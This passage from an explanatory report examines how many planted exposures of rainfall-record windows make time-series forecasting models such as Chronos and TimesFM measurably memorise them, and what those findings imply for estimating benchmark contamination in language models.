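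- The share test counts how many of the ten planted windows improved more than 95% of the left-out ones did. Each has about a 5% chance of doing so by luck. The chance that four or more of the ten do so is about 0.001, which is below the threshold of 0.05/18, or 0.0028, for 18 combinations. Three would not be enough.
- The mean test compares the average improvement of the ten planted windows with that of the 400, using a t-test that allows the two groups to vary by different amounts.

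A combination counted as detectable if it passed either test. The table gives the smallest number of exposures at which exact copies passed each test. In the extra runs, two of the models were scored after every epoch, which gave results for doses below 10.

| Model | Share test | Mean test |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46M | 20 | 40 |
| Chronos, 709M | 20 | 20 |
| Chronos, 709M, scored after every epoch | 10 | 8 |
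| TimesFM, 200M and 500M | 10 | None |
| TimesFM, 200M, scored after every epoch | 9 | None |
| Lag-Llama | 320 | 80 |
| Moirai, small | None | None |

The tests give different results because they detect different patterns. At 320 exposures, all ten TimesFM windows improved more than the average left-out window, but the amounts varied so much that the average improvement was too uncertain to pass. Lag-Llama showed a clear average improvement at 80 exposures, before enough individual windows stood out. The range of 8 to 80 exposures therefore depends partly on how one defines detection.

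Only TimesFM passed the share test for indirect leaks, at 40 exposures for near-duplicates and at 20 for blends of a window with other records. Yang and colleagues suggest that TimesFM's loss, which rewards accurate point forecasts, may make near-copies more useful, but they didn't test this.

They also checked that their detectors could respond to a leak. Four loss-based scores had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.50 on the accidental leak, but at least 0.99 on exact copies after 320 planted exposures. In brief fine-tuning, windows with 32 planted copies required much less change to the model's parameters than windows the model had never trained on, while the gauges in Chronos's original training files required no less change than the other gauges.

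### Why the accidental leak left so little trace

The presence of a record in the training files doesn't show how often the model trained on it. Yang and colleagues estimated this from Chronos's published settings, assuming uniform random sampling. The training program cut each example at random from one of 10 million series, many of them mixtures of several records. The steps of the estimate are roughly as follows:

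1. Each of the 10 million series supplied about 4.6 training examples.
2. About 119,000 of the series came unmixed from the collection that includes the rain gauges, so they supplied about 549,000 examples with an average length of 524 days.
3. These examples covered about 287 million days in total. The collection contains 6,090 records with an average of 38,653 days, or 235 million days.
4. The average day therefore appeared about 287/235, or 1.2, times.

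A given window appeared whole only if a long enough example started on its first day. About 421,000 examples were long enough, and they could start on any of roughly 235 million days, so the expected number of exposures was about 0.0018. Chronos trained on each day about once in unmixed form and in about six mixtures, but almost never on a given window as a whole.

This fits the planted results, in which even the more sensitive models showed no detectable effect after one exposure. But that test used only ten windows per model. One window stood out for the larger Chronos model and none did for TimesFM, which is compatible with true shares as high as 45% and 31%, respectively. The accidental exposures were also to overlapping pieces of a window, and nobody measured how many pieces have the same effect as one complete copy.

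Yang and colleagues give three reasons why their continued training makes memorisation easier than pre-training does:

- Planted windows made up 19% of the corpus, compared with perhaps one window in ten million in real pre-training.
- The model went through the corpus ten times, whereas Chronos's pre-training covered each day about once.
- No other training followed that could overwrite the planted windows.

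All three suggest that pre-training would need more exposures than the planted experiment did. Yang and colleagues caution that this supports at most the direction of the correction, not its size. Larger models would need fewer exposures, however, since the 709-million-parameter Chronos memorised more readily than the smaller one.

### Applying the rainfall results to language models

The most important difference is how the data reach the model. A web page that quotes an MMLU question usually contains the whole question and may include the answer. Chronos's training program cut the rain records at random places, so a whole test window almost never appeared in training. The small advantage for these gauges therefore doesn't imply a small advantage for a benchmark with complete copies in the training data. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a single copy of a test set was enough to lower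 a language model's loss.

Another difference is that Yang and colleagues measured loss, while most benchmarks measure correct answers, and there is no standard way to convert one into the other. Rainfall also offers few opportunities to reason, so the study can't show whether a model would use a leaked example to solve similar problems, as seems to have happened with MuSR.

The methods of controlled exposure experiments apply to accidental leakage better than their numerical results do. Researchers with access to a language model's training data could verify which benchmark items it contains, estimate how often the model trained on them, and compare them with similar items from the same source and period. They could then plant other items from that source a known number of times to check whether their measurements would have detected an effect.

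### Which results transfer

The direction of an effect is the result that transfers best from simulated to accidental leakage. More copies of an item and its answer, in a format close to the test's, usually raise the score, and more training on fresh text afterwards usually reduces the gain. These patterns recur across models and tasks, and the way training works plausibly explains them. In one exception, leaking WinoGrande in the wrong format lowered Hubble's scores, so even the direction needs checking for an unusual kind of leak.

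The ordering of conditions transfers fairly well from simulated to accidental leakage when only one feature changes. Complete translation pairs inflated scores more than single sentences did, and accidental leaks seem unlikely to reverse this. Evidence from both controlled experiments and released models suggests that larger models tend to gain more. Orderings are less reliable when several features change together. For example, spread-out copies and late copies came out in opposite orders in the translation experiments and Hubble.

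The size of the inflation in one experiment is a poor guide to its size elsewhere. Four copies raised scores by about 16 points in one of Bordt's models but only about one point in another of almost the same size, which trained on much more text. A developer who finds four copies of a test question therefore can't look up the resulting inflation in a published table. Estimating it would take a new experiment that matches the model's size, the amount of training text, and the format and timing of the leak. Even then, it would be wise to report a range of estimates to reflect the features the developer can't determine.

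Detection thresholds transfer least well. In the rainfall study, the number of exposures needed for detection differed tenfold between models, and Moirai showed no effect at any dose. For Lag-Llama, changing only the test moved the threshold from 80 to 320 exposures. A threshold also depends on the number of test items, because a larger sample can reveal a smaller effect. A result such as "not detectable below ten exposures" therefore applies to a particular experiment and does not establish ten copies as a safe limit for training data.
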